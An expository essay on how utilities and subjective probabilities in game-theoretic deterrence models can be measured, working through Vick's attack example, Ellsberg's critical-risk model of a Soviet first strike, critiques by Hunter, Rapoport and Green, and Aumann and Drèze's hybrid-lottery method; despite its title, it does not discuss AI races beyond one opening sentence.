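# Measuring Subjective Probability and Utility in Game-Theoretic Models of Deterrence and AI Races

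## What the utilities and probabilities in a deterrence model stand for

Deterrence is the attempt to prevent an attack by making the attacker expect worse consequences from attacking than from holding back. Since the early Cold War, strategists have studied it with game theory, the mathematics of decisions in which each side's result depends on what the other side does. More recent authors have applied the same tools to governments and companies racing to build powerful artificial intelligence. Both kinds of model need utilities and subjective probabilities. A utility is a number representing how much a player prefers an outcome. A subjective probability is a number between 0 and 1 representing how strongly a player believes that something will happen. Getting these numbers is harder than using them to work out whether a player should attack or wait, race or pause, which is mostly arithmetic.

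Vick (1983), in *Some Thoughts on Deterrence*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, gave a small example. A country is deciding whether to attack. It puts the chance of retaliation at 80%, and an attack followed by retaliation has a utility of −10 for it. An attack that goes unanswered has a utility of 10, and holding back has a utility of 0. The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

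Attack: 0.8 × (−10) + 0.2 × 10 = −6

Hold back: 1 × 0 = 0

So the country holds back. Vick also kept the three utilities fixed and solved for the probability of retaliation at which the two options have equal expected utility, which is 0.5. The country is deterred if it believes the probability is higher than that.

Vick made up the utility of −10 for retaliation rather than taking it from the leader's own account of his preferences, the leader's past conduct, or an estimate of casualties. He acknowledged that the numbers a theorist inserts are "truly arbitrary" and that neither Soviet nor American decision-makers explicitly used such calculations. If he had chosen −2 instead, retaliation would still be the worst of the three outcomes, but attacking would have an expected utility of 0.4, and the country would attack. We can learn about an actual country from the model only if some fact makes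 −10 right and −2 wrong.

### Utility as a record of choices between gambles

Economists faced this problem before strategists did. One school, the ordinalists, held that preferences have only an order. Ordinal numbers give that order (first, second, third), while cardinal numbers also give the relative size of the gaps. Expected utility requires the gaps, because an average of ranks is meaningless. According to the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the philosopher Frank Ramsey recognized in 1926 that choices made under uncertainty could solve the problem, because they reveal more about a person's preferences than their order. The mathematician John von Neumann rediscovered the idea, and he and Morgenstern published a simpler version in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* in 1944. Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility assigns numbers to outcomes, scaled so that a person prefers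 the gamble with the higher average utility.

The standard gamble is the usual way to measure a utility. Suppose a leader ranks unanswered victory best, retaliation worst, and peace somewhere between. An analyst assigns victory a utility of 100 and retaliation 0, both arbitrary values, then asks the leader to choose between certain peace and a lottery that yields victory with probability *p* and retaliation otherwise. The leader may well prefer the lottery when *p* is 0.99 and surely prefers peace when *p* is 0.01. At some value in between, he likes the two equally. If that value is 0.5, peace has a utility of 50.

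Suppose next that the leader is indifferent between a negotiated concession and a 0.7 chance of victory. The concession then has a utility of 70. Because 70 is two fifths of the way from peace (50) to victory (100), he should also be indifferent between the concession and a lottery with a 40% chance of victory and a 60% chance of peace. Asking him to compare the two therefore tests the measurement. If he isn't indifferent, no von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function describes his preferences.

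Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, proved that exactly one point of indifference exists for any person whose choices satisfy his postulates. The proof does not allow for infinitely bad outcomes, which matters in this field because talk of utter destruction might suggest giving retaliation a utility of minus infinity. Vick tried this and found that any chance of retaliation above zero would then deter. He thought this absurd in practice, because someone for whom death has a utility of minus infinity should never fly from Los Angeles to New York, yet people do. Vick concluded that people treat very small probabilities as zero. A simpler explanation is that a passenger who accepts a tiny risk of death for the sake of a trip has a finite utility for death, however low. Under either explanation, a faint threat of retaliation may fail to deter, but observing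 that people fly does not show whether the reason is how they handle probabilities or what their utilities are.

The standard gamble also changes how one should read Vick's figure of 0.5. Take the leader's 100, 50 and 0, subtract 50 from each and divide by 5. The result is 10, 0 and −10, which are Vick's utilities. His break-even probability is then no discovery about the attacker. It is the leader's answer to the standard gamble, which went into the utilities at the start and comes out again at the end. A modeller who has no idea how likely retaliation would have to be before this leader held back does not know the leader's utilities either. (Critical risk, the probability of being attacked at which a state would be indifferent between striking first and waiting, is a threshold of the same kind.)

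### What the scale leaves out

Rescaling the utilities from 100, 50 and 0 to 10, 0 and −10 changed no choice. On the first scale, attacking has an expected utility of 20 and holding back has 50; on the second, they have −6 and 0. Savage proved that multiplying a person's utilities by any positive number and adding any constant gives another valid set of utilities for that person, and that no other change does. The zero and the unit are therefore arbitrary, much as they are for temperature, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* cites as an example of such a scale. A rise from 10 to 30 degrees Celsius is twice a rise from 10 to 20, and this remains true when the readings are converted to Fahrenheit. But 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10, because the same readings in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. For utilities, too, only ratios of differences have meaning.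 The break-even probability is such a ratio, since it is the gap between victory and peace divided by the gap between victory and retaliation, or 10/20 on the second scale.

It follows that two players' utilities cannot be compared. If a model assigns war a utility of −10 for one state and −50 for the other, this does not show that the second state fears war more. Multiplying all of the first state's utilities by 10 changes its figure for war to −100 but leaves every choice it makes the same. Casualties can be compared, because a count of the dead has the same unit in both countries. The claim that one government would accept more deaths than another for the same prize therefore makes sense, and evidence can bear on it.

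Some conclusions depend only on the order of the utilities, not on the size of the gaps between them. Zagare's chapter *Game Theory* describes an arms race between two states using only ranks, from 4 for the best outcome to 1 for the worst. Each state most prefers to arm while its rival does not, followed by mutual restraint, an arms race, and being unarmed against an armed rival. If the rival holds back, arming brings 4 instead of 3, and if the rival arms, it brings 2 instead of 1. Arming is still better in both cases if the ranks are replaced with 1,000, 3, 2 and −50. Vick's attacker has no option that is better whatever the victim does, so Vick's conclusion depends on the size of the gaps.

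According to the encyclopedia article *Utility, Von Neumann-Morgenstern*, such utility is cardinal only because it is a linear transformation of the probabilities in the lotteries, and it is not cardinal in any other context. Zagare's description of a cardinal scale as one that shows intensity of preference as well as rank therefore claims too much if taken literally. A leader who rejects every lottery with less than a 90% chance of victory may value peace highly or may just dislike taking chances, and peace gets the same utility in either case.

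### Belief as a choice between bets

A standard gamble specifies its probabilities as part of the offer, but nobody supplies the probability that Moscow will fire back in a crisis. The 0.8 in Vick's example therefore has to come from some other source.

Ramsey derived both utilities and probabilities from preferences, and *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* gives the order of his steps. He begins with a proposition whose truth does not matter to the person and which the person thinks is as likely to be true as false. A person thinks this if they are indifferent between a bet that pays the better of two prizes if the proposition is true and the worse if it is false, and the same bet with the prizes swapped. The proposition can then be used like a fair coin. If a person is indifferent between one outcome for certain and an even chance of two others, the utility of the first is halfway between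 the utilities of the other two. Enough of these comparisons produce a full utility scale. The last step uses the utilities to measure beliefs. Suppose a person is indifferent between an outcome of utility 20 and a bet that yields an outcome of utility 100 if a rival stays passive and one of utility 0 if it does not. The person's degree of belief that the rival stays passive is then 20/100, or 0.2.

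Savage starts with belief. In his example, a man has two eggs, one brown and one white, and we want to know which he thinks is more likely to be good. We offer him a dollar if the egg he names turns out to be good. If he names the brown egg, we infer that he thinks it is more likely to be good. Savage assumes that the size of the prize doesn't affect the choice. He also promises to exchange both eggs for good ones whatever happens, so that the dollar is the man's only stake in the answer. Nobody can offer a similar guarantee against the consequences of a nuclear strike.

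Savage objected to measuring a person's probabilities by asking about them. He doubted that "more probable to me" is a notion clear enough to ask about, and even if it were, he saw no reason to think that the answers would have much to do with what the person does when something is at stake. A person may also have a probability of, say, 0.25 for a politician's re-election without knowing it. *On rereading Savage* (2021) compares a related method, in which a person must name betting odds that leave no opponent a risk-free profit, to dividing a cake by having one child cut and the other choose.

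To turn "more probable" into a number, we can compare the event with tosses of a coin that the person is convinced is fair. Three tosses give eight sequences that are equally probable for him. If he would rather stake a prize on retaliation than on any six of the eight, but would rather stake it on any seven than on retaliation, his probability of retaliation lies between 6/8 and 7/8. Ten tosses give 1,024 sequences and a much narrower interval. Savage's own postulate is more abstract, but it also lets us derive numbers from comparisons.

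His full result is stronger and derives both probabilities and utilities from a person's preferences, without assuming that either is known. Savage defines an act as any assignment of a consequence to each possible state of the world. If a person can rank all acts, and the ranking satisfies seven postulates, then exactly one set of probabilities and one utility function, apart from the choice of zero and unit, fit the ranking, meaning that the person prefers one act to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. Savage adds a technical condition to exclude acts of unlimited value.

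The ranking has to cover all acts, including ones that no government will ever face, such as one that gains a province if the rival retaliates and loses a capital if it does not. History provides only a handful of actual choices, and each yields only an inequality. Suppose a state did not attack, and that unanswered victory would have had a utility of 10. Its leader may have thought retaliation likely but bearable, with a probability of 0.8 and a utility of −10, or unlikely but terrible, with a probability of 0.1 and a utility of −100. Both pairs are consistent with the decision not to attack.

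Savage knew that preferences are hard to measure even when the subject is willing. Suppose a hot man prefers a swim to a shower and a shower to a beer. Offered all three, he takes the swim, which doesn't show how he ranks the other two. Asking him to choose between them afterward doesn't help, because he would be choosing with a swim already coming. The economist W. Allen Wallis suggested to Savage that the man rank all three, then receive whichever he ranked higher of two drawn at random. This works for small stakes, but Savage pointed out that offering real choices with expensive consequences costs the experimenter a great deal and raises moral and legal questions. For a person checking the consistency of his own decisions, Savage was content with the question "what would you do if?" Someone studying deterrence, however, wants to know about another person's decisions, and that person may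 have good reason to mislead.

### Whose number, and what would count as measuring it

Three different probabilities often share one name. Vick's 0.8 is the attacker's belief that the victim would retaliate. The victim has to guess this belief, and may guess 0.3. An outside analyst who has seen the victim's standing orders may put the chance of retaliation at 0.95. The attacker uses the 0.8 to decide whether to attack, and the victim uses the 0.3 to estimate how many missiles it must build. The analyst's 0.95 may be the best forecast of the three, but the attacker's decision doesn't depend on it.

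It is easy to confuse a country's own utilities and probabilities with its opponent's estimates of them. In Vick's model of two countries, A and B, each of which can strike or wait, he labels A's utilities as they appear "in B's eyes" and the probability that B attacks as it appears in A's. The condition for A to wait therefore combines B's estimate of what A wants with A's own belief about B. Unless B's estimate is right, the condition describes neither A's reasoning nor B's forecast of it. Vick also warned against assuming that an opponent shares one's own utilities. By American calculations, he wrote, North Vietnam was bound to lose because its casualties were several times those of American forces.

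The probabilities reported in newspapers are usually the analyst's kind. Scientific American's *Why game theory could be critical in a nuclear war* reports an estimate by the physicist David Gross that the risk of nuclear war has risen from 1% to about 2% a year, which he said gives humanity a half-life of around 35 years. This estimate is Gross's own belief. A head of government may not share it, so it cannot stand in for the probability that a particular leader has in mind when deciding whether to strike.

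"Measurable" is also ambiguous. In the strict sense, a quantity is measurable if there is a procedure that could in principle yield its value from observations, as there is for Savage's egg-holder. In the weaker sense, it only needs to have observable consequences. Vick's model gives no procedure for finding the −10, but it meets the weaker standard because it implies that attacking becomes less attractive if the attacker thinks retaliation is more likely and nothing else changes. People use "operationalise" for both senses, though strictly it means stating a procedure that could in principle yield the number. A model can also meet the weaker standard too easily. If a state attacks when the model predicted it would wait, the modeller can always say that the state's utility for retaliation must have been −2.

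Games complicate measurement because the uncertain event is another player's decision, and betting on that decision may change it. Game theorists usually look for an equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In Zagare's arms race, arming on both sides is an equilibrium because a state that disarmed alone would fall from its third-best outcome to its worst. Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium, since either state could do better by arming. If we assume that the players expect the equilibrium, their beliefs about each other follow from the payoffs and need no separate measurement. But someone still has to supply the payoffs, and when a game has several equilibria, the payoffs alone do not determine what each player expects.

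Four questions, then, apply to any number in a model of this kind:

1. Whose number is it: a player's, a rival's estimate, or the analyst's?
2. What procedure yields it?
3. Does the procedure disturb what it measures?
4. Does the model's conclusion depend on the exact value?

Vick's −10 for the utility of retaliation is the analyst's number, although it is labeled as the attacker's. No procedure produced it, so there is no measurement to disturb. If the other numbers stay the same, the conclusion depends only on whether this utility is above or below −2.5. The attacker holds back if it is below and attacks if it is above.

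## Ellsberg's threshold for a Soviet first strike

In Vick's model, the attacker can be certain of peace by holding back. In a nuclear crisis, waiting is dangerous too, because the other side may strike first. Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND economist who also advised the US government on nuclear deterrence, modeled this danger more than twenty years before Vick wrote. His paper, *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960), is a short version of a talk he gave to the American Economic Association.

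In the model, each superpower can choose Strike, an all-out nuclear attack, or Wait, the best alternative to it. The letter u stands for American utilities and v for Soviet ones.

| | Soviet Union waits | Soviet Union strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **United States waits** | No all-out war: u11, v11 | Soviet first strike: u12, v21 |
| **United States strikes** | US first strike: u21, v12 | (no entry) |

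The Soviet utility of striking first is v21, and the Soviet utility of suffering a first strike is v12. The model has six such utilities and two subjective probabilities. Soviet leaders assign probability q to an American strike within a certain period if they themselves wait. American leaders assign the corresponding probability p to a Soviet strike.

Ellsberg treated the v's as American estimates of Soviet utilities, "not held with perfect confidence". To estimate q, an American has to go one step further and estimate what Soviet leaders think Americans will do. He can't set q to zero just because Washington doesn't intend to attack. Ellsberg included a US strike in the diagram mainly because it matters to Soviet calculations, and added that this didn't mean anyone was actively considering one.

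### Deriving the critical risk

If the Soviet Union strikes, it gets v21. If it waits, it gets v12 with probability q and v11 otherwise. Waiting is therefore better when

(1 − q) × v11 + q × v12 > v21

The critical risk is the value of q at which the two sides are equal. Moving the terms around gives v11 − v21 = q × (v11 − v12), and so

critical risk = (v11 − v21) / (v11 − v12)

The top of the fraction is what the Soviet Union loses by striking first, and the bottom is what it loses by suffering an American first strike, both compared with staying at peace. Suppose that peace has a utility of 0, striking first −70 and suffering a first strike −100. The critical risk is then 70/100, or 0.70, so Soviet leaders strike if they put the chance of an American attack above 70%. If the utility of striking first is −90 instead, the critical risk is 0.90. If it is −20, the critical risk is 0.20, and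 a moderately alarming radar report might be enough to start a war.

Casualty estimates, however accurate, do not settle which of these values is right. In an undated draft on the same problem, Ellsberg supposed that 40 million Soviet citizens would die if their country struck first and 200 million if it waited and the United States struck. If utility fell in proportion to deaths, striking first would be a fifth as bad as suffering a first strike, so its utility would be −20 and the critical risk 0.20. But he entered −70 in his matrix, because physical outcomes do not determine utilities. He also allowed that Soviet leaders might see the two disasters as about equally bad, which would put the critical risk close to 1. The same death tolls are therefore compatible with almost any threshold from 0.20 upward.

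Some strategists of the period believed that any major nuclear war would end all life on earth. The draft represents this by giving every kind of war a utility of −100. Striking first then can't be better than waiting, whatever q is. The reasoning is sound, but it depends on a claim about physics and biology that was in dispute.

At the other extreme, deterrence fails at every value of q if v21 is higher than v11. Ellsberg thought this could happen even when both sides had nuclear weapons. He cited the strategist Albert Wohlstetter, who had argued that a surprise attack might leave the United States so little to retaliate with that the Soviet Union would suffer less than it had in past wars, while peace might at some point look very bad to Moscow. President Kennedy's 1961 budget message, which the U.S. Naval Institute (1964) quotes as an authoritative statement of deterrence policy, called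 for forces that could survive a first strike and "inflict unacceptable loss". In the model, Kennedy wanted v21 to be well below v11, which is necessary for deterrence but not sufficient. If the Soviet Union's utilities are 0 for peace, −70 for attacking and −100 for waiting and being struck, it will still attack if it thinks an American strike is 80% likely, because waiting then has an expected utility of −80.

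### The payoff for both sides striking

The published paper has no entry for the case in which both sides strike. The undated draft does. He placed this payoff, v22, between the other two war outcomes. Attacking an enemy that is also attacking can't turn out worse than waiting for its blow, he assumed, nor better than catching it unprepared, and the exact result depends on timing and on how alert each side's forces are. Working out the threshold again with this payoff gives

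(v11 − v21) / ((v11 − v21) + (v22 − v12))

If v22 is −90 and the other utilities are 0, −70 and −100, the threshold is 70/(70 + 10), or about 0.88. It drops to 0.70, the published formula's result, only if v22 equals v21, meaning that a Soviet strike works as well against missiles already launched as against missiles in their silos.

The published paper and the draft define q differently, which explains part of the gap. In the published paper, q is the probability that the United States will strike at some time during a period if the Soviet Union waits. A Soviet attack today would come before the American one and might prevent it, so both sides would rarely strike. In the draft, q is the probability that the United States is choosing to strike at the same moment. The draft's definition fits better when a warning system reports incoming missiles, and in that case the published formula makes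 the Soviet Union look more ready to attack than it would be.

The draft is also more explicit about measurement. In it, Ellsberg wrote that both the Soviet utilities and the Soviet probabilities could in principle be derived from Soviet choices among lottery tickets, following Savage's method. He conceded that estimating even these few values could be very difficult, and proposed starting more modestly, by working out the implications of estimates that people were already making in debates on deterrence. In the published paper, he left out the lottery tickets and assumed in a footnote that some set of utility numbers exists for which the decision-maker's actual choices maximize expected utility.

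### Measuring the threshold

Suppose a Soviet leader ranks peace best, striking first second, and suffering an American first strike worst. Suppose also that someone could put the standard gamble to him, a choice between striking first for certain and a lottery with a stated probability of an American first strike and peace otherwise. If he is indifferent when that probability is 0.70, striking first has a utility of −70 on the scale used above.

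But this lottery is the option of waiting, so the leader has in effect been asked how likely an American attack would have to be before he attacked. His answer of 70% becomes a utility of −70, which the formula for the critical risk converts back into 0.70. To measure the utility of striking first in this way, one must already know the decision that the utility was meant to predict. Vick's break-even probability had the same defect.

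The exercise is not empty, for two reasons. First, the leader's answer reflects only what he wants, not what he believes about the Americans, so a prediction that combines his wants and beliefs could turn out false. Second, the version with a payoff for both sides striking needs another gamble to find v22, so the threshold is calculated from two answers and differs from each of them.

Even a leader willing to report q might not have a single value for it. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described people who, when the odds are vague, deliberately act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates suggest. Also, if an American envoy asked Soviet leaders how likely an American attack would have to be for them to launch their missiles, the question would give them a reason to think an attack had become more likely.

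### Vulnerable missiles in Europe

In Ellsberg's own example, which puts no numbers on the utilities, the United States wants to strengthen deterrence by placing intermediate-range missiles in Europe that are unprotected, fixed in place and slow to launch. A planner who looks only at v21 will approve, because more American missiles mean more retaliation. But they make a Soviet first strike only slightly less attractive, since Soviet bombers and medium-range missiles could destroy them without warning.

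The missiles have larger effects on v12 and u21. They would do great damage if the United States fired them first, so v12 drops sharply and u21, the American utility of striking first, rises sharply. The drop in v12 lowers the Soviet critical risk. If v21 drops by 2 and v12 by 20, for instance, the risk goes from 70/100 to 72/120, or 0.60. (The utility of −100 still marks the old outcome, so a worse one can fall below it.) The rise in u21 lowers the American critical risk, which is the same fraction with u in place of v. Soviet leaders can see this and may raise their estimate q of an American attack. If Washington notices their alarm, p goes up too. Ellsberg took this loop from the economist Thomas Schelling, who called it "the reciprocal fear of surprise attack".

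On the American side, this argument hardly depends on the values of the utilities, because the critical risk falls whenever u21 rises and u12 stays the same. On the Soviet side, v21 and v12 both drop. The drop in v21 raises the critical risk and the drop in v12 lowers it, so the critical risk falls only if the drop in v21 is smaller than the drop in v12 multiplied by the old critical risk. If v21 drops by 5 and v12 by 20, a critical risk of 70/100 falls to 75/120, or about 0.63, but a critical risk of 20/100 rises to 25/120, or about 0.21. The same missiles would therefore make a Soviet government with the first critical risk readier to strike and one with the second slightly less ready.

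The example thus depends on the sizes of the changes as well as their directions, since one drop must be small and the other large. That judgment is much easier to defend than a figure of −70, because it relies on facts about where the missiles are and how long they take to launch, and it can hold even if estimates of Soviet preferences are quite inaccurate.

Besides the critical risk, Ellsberg proposed a second measure of how reliable deterrence is, the expected utility of waiting minus that of striking. If this margin is wide, Soviet leaders can suffer a setback such as a lost limited war or an uprising at home and still prefer to wait, and they will take more care to avoid accidents and hasty decisions. If q is 0.05, waiting has an expected utility of −5 before the missiles arrive and striking has one of −70, so the margin is 65. With the first pair of drops, 2 and 20, the expected utilities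 are −6 for waiting and −72 for striking, and the margin is 66. Deterrence has become slightly more reliable by this measure but less reliable by the critical risk.

If q is 0.20 to begin with, the margin shrinks from 50 to 48. If the missiles frighten Soviet leaders enough to raise q from 0.05 to 0.15, the margin shrinks from 65 to 54. The case against the missiles therefore depends partly on how much they would raise q, which no one had measured. Ellsberg said only that the move "might be associated with" a higher probability of a Soviet strike.

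His preferred alternatives depended much less on such guesses. They were missile submarines, bombers kept in the air, and missiles that were mobile or in hardened shelters. These make American retaliation more certain without adding much to an American first strike, so v21 drops and v12 stays about the same. The critical risk then rises and the margin widens for any starting utilities and any q. When v21 has fallen as low as v12, the critical risk is 1, so Soviet leaders would have no reason to strike even if certain of an American attack. In a footnote that refers to the strategist Herman Kahn, Ellsberg also considered leading Moscow to expect annihilation if it struck first, but a campaign that spared its cities if war began in any other way. Striking first would then be Moscow's worst outcome.

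### Realistic ranges of values

Hunter (1972), in *Some Aspects of a Decision-Making Model in Nuclear Deterrence Theory*, examined whether the model could predict the effect of new weapons in general. He worked out the conditions under which the critical risk and the margin rise together, and under which one rises while the other stays constant. He argued that checking whether these conditions hold takes so much information that a policy-maker could not use them. Within the realistic ranges he listed for changes in v21, v12 and q, both the critical risk and the margin could rise or fall. He also looked at typical changes in forces, with brief treatments of anti-missile defenses and of missiles that carry several separately aimed warheads, and concluded that the model does not predict how such changes affect deterrence.

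Missiles with several warheads illustrate the difficulty. Each one can do more damage in retaliation if it survives a Soviet attack, which lowers v21, and more damage in an American first strike, which lowers v12. Suppose, for illustration, we know only that each utility drops by between 2 and 20. Starting again from 0, −70 and −100, the new critical risk could be as low as 72/120, or 0.60, and as high as 90/102, or 0.88. The old value of 0.70 lies inside this range, so we don't know whether the new missiles make a Soviet strike more or less tempting.

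Hunter's result limits how widely the argument about missiles in Europe can be applied, though it does not refute the argument for those missiles, where the two drops were plainly of different sizes. The model gives a clear answer for a weapon that mainly affects one utility, but many of the weapons that governments debated around 1970 affected several at once.

### The charge that strategists invented their numbers

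By then the strategists had also met more basic objections. The mathematical biologist Anatol Rapoport, a leading game theorist, published *Strategy and Conscience* in 1964. In *Must Strategy and Conscience Be Disjoined?*, Burns (1965) writes that the book's first part criticizes theories of rational decision, its second covers the pitfalls of strategic thinking, and its third pleads for understanding between the superpowers and sets out a different way of thinking, centered on conscience. According to a 1970 review in The New York Review of Books, Rapoport charged that strategists treated the Cold War as a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and that their idea of rationality left out what people feel about killing other people.

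Neither charge seriously weakens Ellsberg's model. It has separate utilities for each side, and both sides may well prefer peace to every kind of war. It also allows for feeling, because a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility represents what a person would choose, whatever the motive. If a Soviet leader is horrified at killing millions of Americans, v21 is lower and the critical risk is higher. Rapoport's second charge does apply to an analyst who estimates v21 from Soviet casualties alone, because that analyst would set the critical risk too low for such a leader.

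The reviewer in The New York Review of Books also warned that such payoffs can only be rough, and that stating the results as exact figures may hide this. A critical risk of 0.70 looks like a finding, but it is no more reliable than the payoff of −70 used to calculate it.

Philip Green objected to the numbers themselves in *Social Scientists and Nuclear Deterrence*, an article on the theme of his 1966 book *Deadly Logic*. He granted that von Neumann and Morgenstern had shown how to put numerical weights on values in theory, but he saw no reason to believe that anyone could do it in practice for the goods at stake in national survival. He thought that how much a nuclear power would put up with in a crisis was a question for scholars of world politics and for the "inspired guesswork of statesmen". He also thought that calculation lends false weight to an argument, because a mathematically derived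 conclusion looks more substantial than a personal opinion even though its assumptions are also personal opinions unless someone gives reasons for them.

Green cited Ellsberg's paper, but he seems to have had Kahn in mind when he wrote of figures that were figments of the imagination. He complained that Kahn's estimates of the dead in a "likely" nuclear attack ran from 2 million to 90 million. The published version of Ellsberg's model contains no such figures; the −70 appears only in the draft. Green also faulted deterrence theorists for assuming that the analyst and the decision-maker see the situation the same way. Ellsberg had given mistaken American estimates of Soviet thinking as one reason p might stay above zero even when deterrence appeared to hold.

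Some years before either critic's book appeared, Ellsberg had also written that the scheme was at most "a machine for asking useful questions" and for a first test of answers that other people put forward. He said it was in no sense a machine for providing answers. One such test is to check whether a recommendation is consistent with the estimates of the person making it, which does not require the estimates to be reliable.

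An official might say that the Soviet Union would suffer almost as much by striking first as by being struck, say −90 against −100, and also warn that a single ambiguous radar signal could lead Soviet leaders to decide on an attack. The first claim implies a critical risk of 0.90, so the signal would have to leave them at least 90% sure that the Americans were attacking. An ambiguous signal would not make them that sure, so the two claims contradict each other, even if −90 doesn't reflect what Soviet leaders want. The official can withdraw one of the claims or explain that he meant a panicked or unauthorized launch, which is a different danger and calls for different precautions.

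Green's objection does not defeat this use of the model, because the official supplied the numbers and has to answer for them. That defense does not cover advice to a government, which Ellsberg also gave. His case for submarines and hardened missiles requires knowing only whether one utility rises or falls, while his case against the missiles in Europe requires comparing two changes and guessing at Soviet fears. Advice that depended on whether v21 was −70 or −20 would require a measurement that no one had made. Ellsberg complained that policy-makers tended to reject abstract frameworks as too simple and then decide using cruder models that they never wrote down. The planner who approves the European missiles because they add to retaliation does this by assuming, probably without noticing, that v12, u21 and q will stay the same.

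## Measuring a belief about an adversary by offering bets

Ellsberg's case against unprotected missiles in Europe depended partly on how much they would raise q, the probability that Soviet leaders assigned to an American attack. To measure q by Savage's method, one would look for a lottery ticket with known odds that a Soviet leader likes exactly as much as a bet that pays the same prize if America attacks.

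In *Assessing Strategic Risk* (2005), the game theorist Robert Aumann and the economist Jacques Drèze pointed out a flaw in this method when the event is another player's decision. Unlike a bet on rain, a bet on an opponent's choice can change how likely that choice is, because the choice depends on what the person he faces can do, and the bet gives that person a new option. Offering the bet therefore changes the game, and the probability it yields may be wrong for the original one.

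### A side bet that changes the game

A side bet might avoid this. It leaves the player's options unchanged and pays her an extra amount if her opponent makes a particular move. Aumann and Drèze tested the idea on a small game in which Rowena chooses Top or Bottom while Colin chooses Left or Right. The payoffs are in dollars, Rowena's first, and both players' utility is proportional to money. The first side bet pays Rowena $8 if Colin plays Left. The second pays Colin $8 if Rowena plays Top.

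| Moves | Original game | With Rowena's side bet | With both side bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top, Left | 1, 1 | 9, 1 | 9, 9 |
| Top, Right | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 8 |
| Bottom, Left | 0, 0 | 8, 0 | 8, 0 |
| Bottom, Right | 7, 7 | 7, 7 | 7, 7 |

Suppose Rowena believes Colin will play Right with probability r. In the original game, Top is worth 1 − r to her and Bottom is worth 7r, so Bottom is better exactly when r is above 1/8. Her side bet adds 8(1 − r) to each, making Top worth 9(1 − r) and Bottom worth 8(1 − r) + 7r, so the threshold is still 1/8. The same arithmetic applies to Colin, who prefers Right in all three games if he believes Rowena will play Bottom with probability above 1/8. The three games therefore have the same equilibria, including Top with Left and Bottom with Right.

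The players may nevertheless expect a different equilibrium. In the original game, Bottom with Right is the obvious choice because it gives each of them 7, while Top with Left gives each only 1. With both side bets in place, Top with Left gives each of them 9, which is more than the 7 from Bottom with Right. The game is now a Stag Hunt, in which the best outcome for both requires a risky move. Top could leave Rowena with nothing, while Bottom guarantees her at least 7. Harsanyi and Selten's theory of equilibrium selection selects Bottom with Right in the original game and Top with Left in the Stag Hunt.

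Suppose that theory's predictions are correct. In the original game, Rowena's probability that Colin will play Left is close to 0. After both bets, it is close to 1, so she values her side bet at nearly the full 8. An observer who used the bet to measure her belief about the original game would wrongly put her probability for Left close to 1.

The example needs two bets because its argument compares the game before either bet with the game after both. If side bets never changed the expected play, it would be the same in both games. It differs, so at least one of the bets must matter. Rowena's bet alone changes what she wants Colin to do. In the original game her best outcome requires him to play Right, but once she holds the bet she gets 8 or 9 if he plays Left and at most 7 if he plays Right. Similarly, a government with a large bet on a rival's attack would have some reason to welcome the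 attack, and a rival that heard of the bet might fear a provocation.

A stake of 8 is larger than any payoff in the original game. With two side bets of less than 6, Top with Left would still give each player less than 7, and the reason for expecting a different outcome would disappear. So the example does not rule out measuring beliefs with small bets. Aumann and Drèze accepted that side bets would work among players who all know that the bets don't essentially change how any of them plays. An observer would have to know this about the players before he could learn anything from the bets.

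Aumann and Drèze objected that hiding the bet from Colin doesn't solve the problem. If he thinks Rowena might have a secret bet, they argued, his suspicion already changes the game. If he knows that she has none, she cannot have one, since nobody can know something false. This objection is stronger against using secret bets to define probability than against using them to measure it in practice. Colin can be confident that there is no bet and be mistaken, and we could then learn from Rowena's answer what she expects of a man who suspects nothing. In a nuclear crisis, though, each side has intelligence services whose job is to discover such secrets.

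### Comparing outcomes with moves already available

Aumann and Drèze's own solution starts from Rowena's preferences over what they call hybrid lotteries, and it adds no bets to the game. A hybrid lottery has known odds, and each prize is either an outcome of the game, which Rowena receives without playing, or a turn at playing the game with a strategy she already has.

The Soviet leader in the earlier example assigns a utility of 0 to peace, −70 to striking first and −100 to suffering an American first strike. We could ask him to compare waiting in the actual crisis with a lottery that has a 5% chance of an American first strike and a 95% chance of peace. If he likes them equally, waiting has an expected utility of −5, so his q, the probability he assigns to an American first strike if he waits, must be 0.05. He could already wait, so the comparison gives him no new move that might alarm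 Washington.

To prove the theorem, Aumann and Drèze assumed that Rowena's preferences over hybrid lotteries satisfy the usual von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. They also assumed that she prefers one lottery to another if it leads to something she prefers whatever Colin does. From these assumptions, they proved that there are utilities for the outcomes and probabilities for Colin's moves such that she prefers one lottery to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. Replacing one of these probabilities with a coin or roulette wheel of the same probability would not change her preferences.

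The proof represents each lottery by a list of its utilities to Rowena, one for each move Colin might make. Her overall value for the lottery depends only on this list, and the second assumption implies that it rises if every utility on the list rises. The first assumption implies that the value of a mixture of two lotteries is the same mixture of their values. Any valuation with these properties is a weighted sum of the utilities plus a constant, with no negative weights. Dividing each weight by the total of the weights gives her probabilities, which add up to 1.

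Unlike the person in Savage's theorem, Rowena ranks only the lotteries that she can build from outcomes and existing strategies, so several sets of probabilities may fit her preferences. Suppose the Soviet leader thinks the United States might wait, launch a limited strike or launch an all-out strike. If he waits, his utilities are 0, −50 and −100 respectively. If he strikes first, his utility is −70 whatever the Americans had planned. If his expected utility from waiting is −10, he may assign a probability of 0.2 to a limited strike and 0 to an all-out strike, or 0 to a limited strike and 0.1 to an all-out strike. His preferences over hybrid lotteries would be the same under either belief.

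The leader can decide without knowing which of the two beliefs he holds, because waiting is worth −10 under either. *Assessing strategic risk* (2009), the revised version of the paper, summarizes the result by stating that the probabilities need not be unique but the expected utilities are. The ambiguity matters more to an American planner, because assurances that Washington has no plans for a limited strike would calm a leader with the first belief but have no effect on one with the second.

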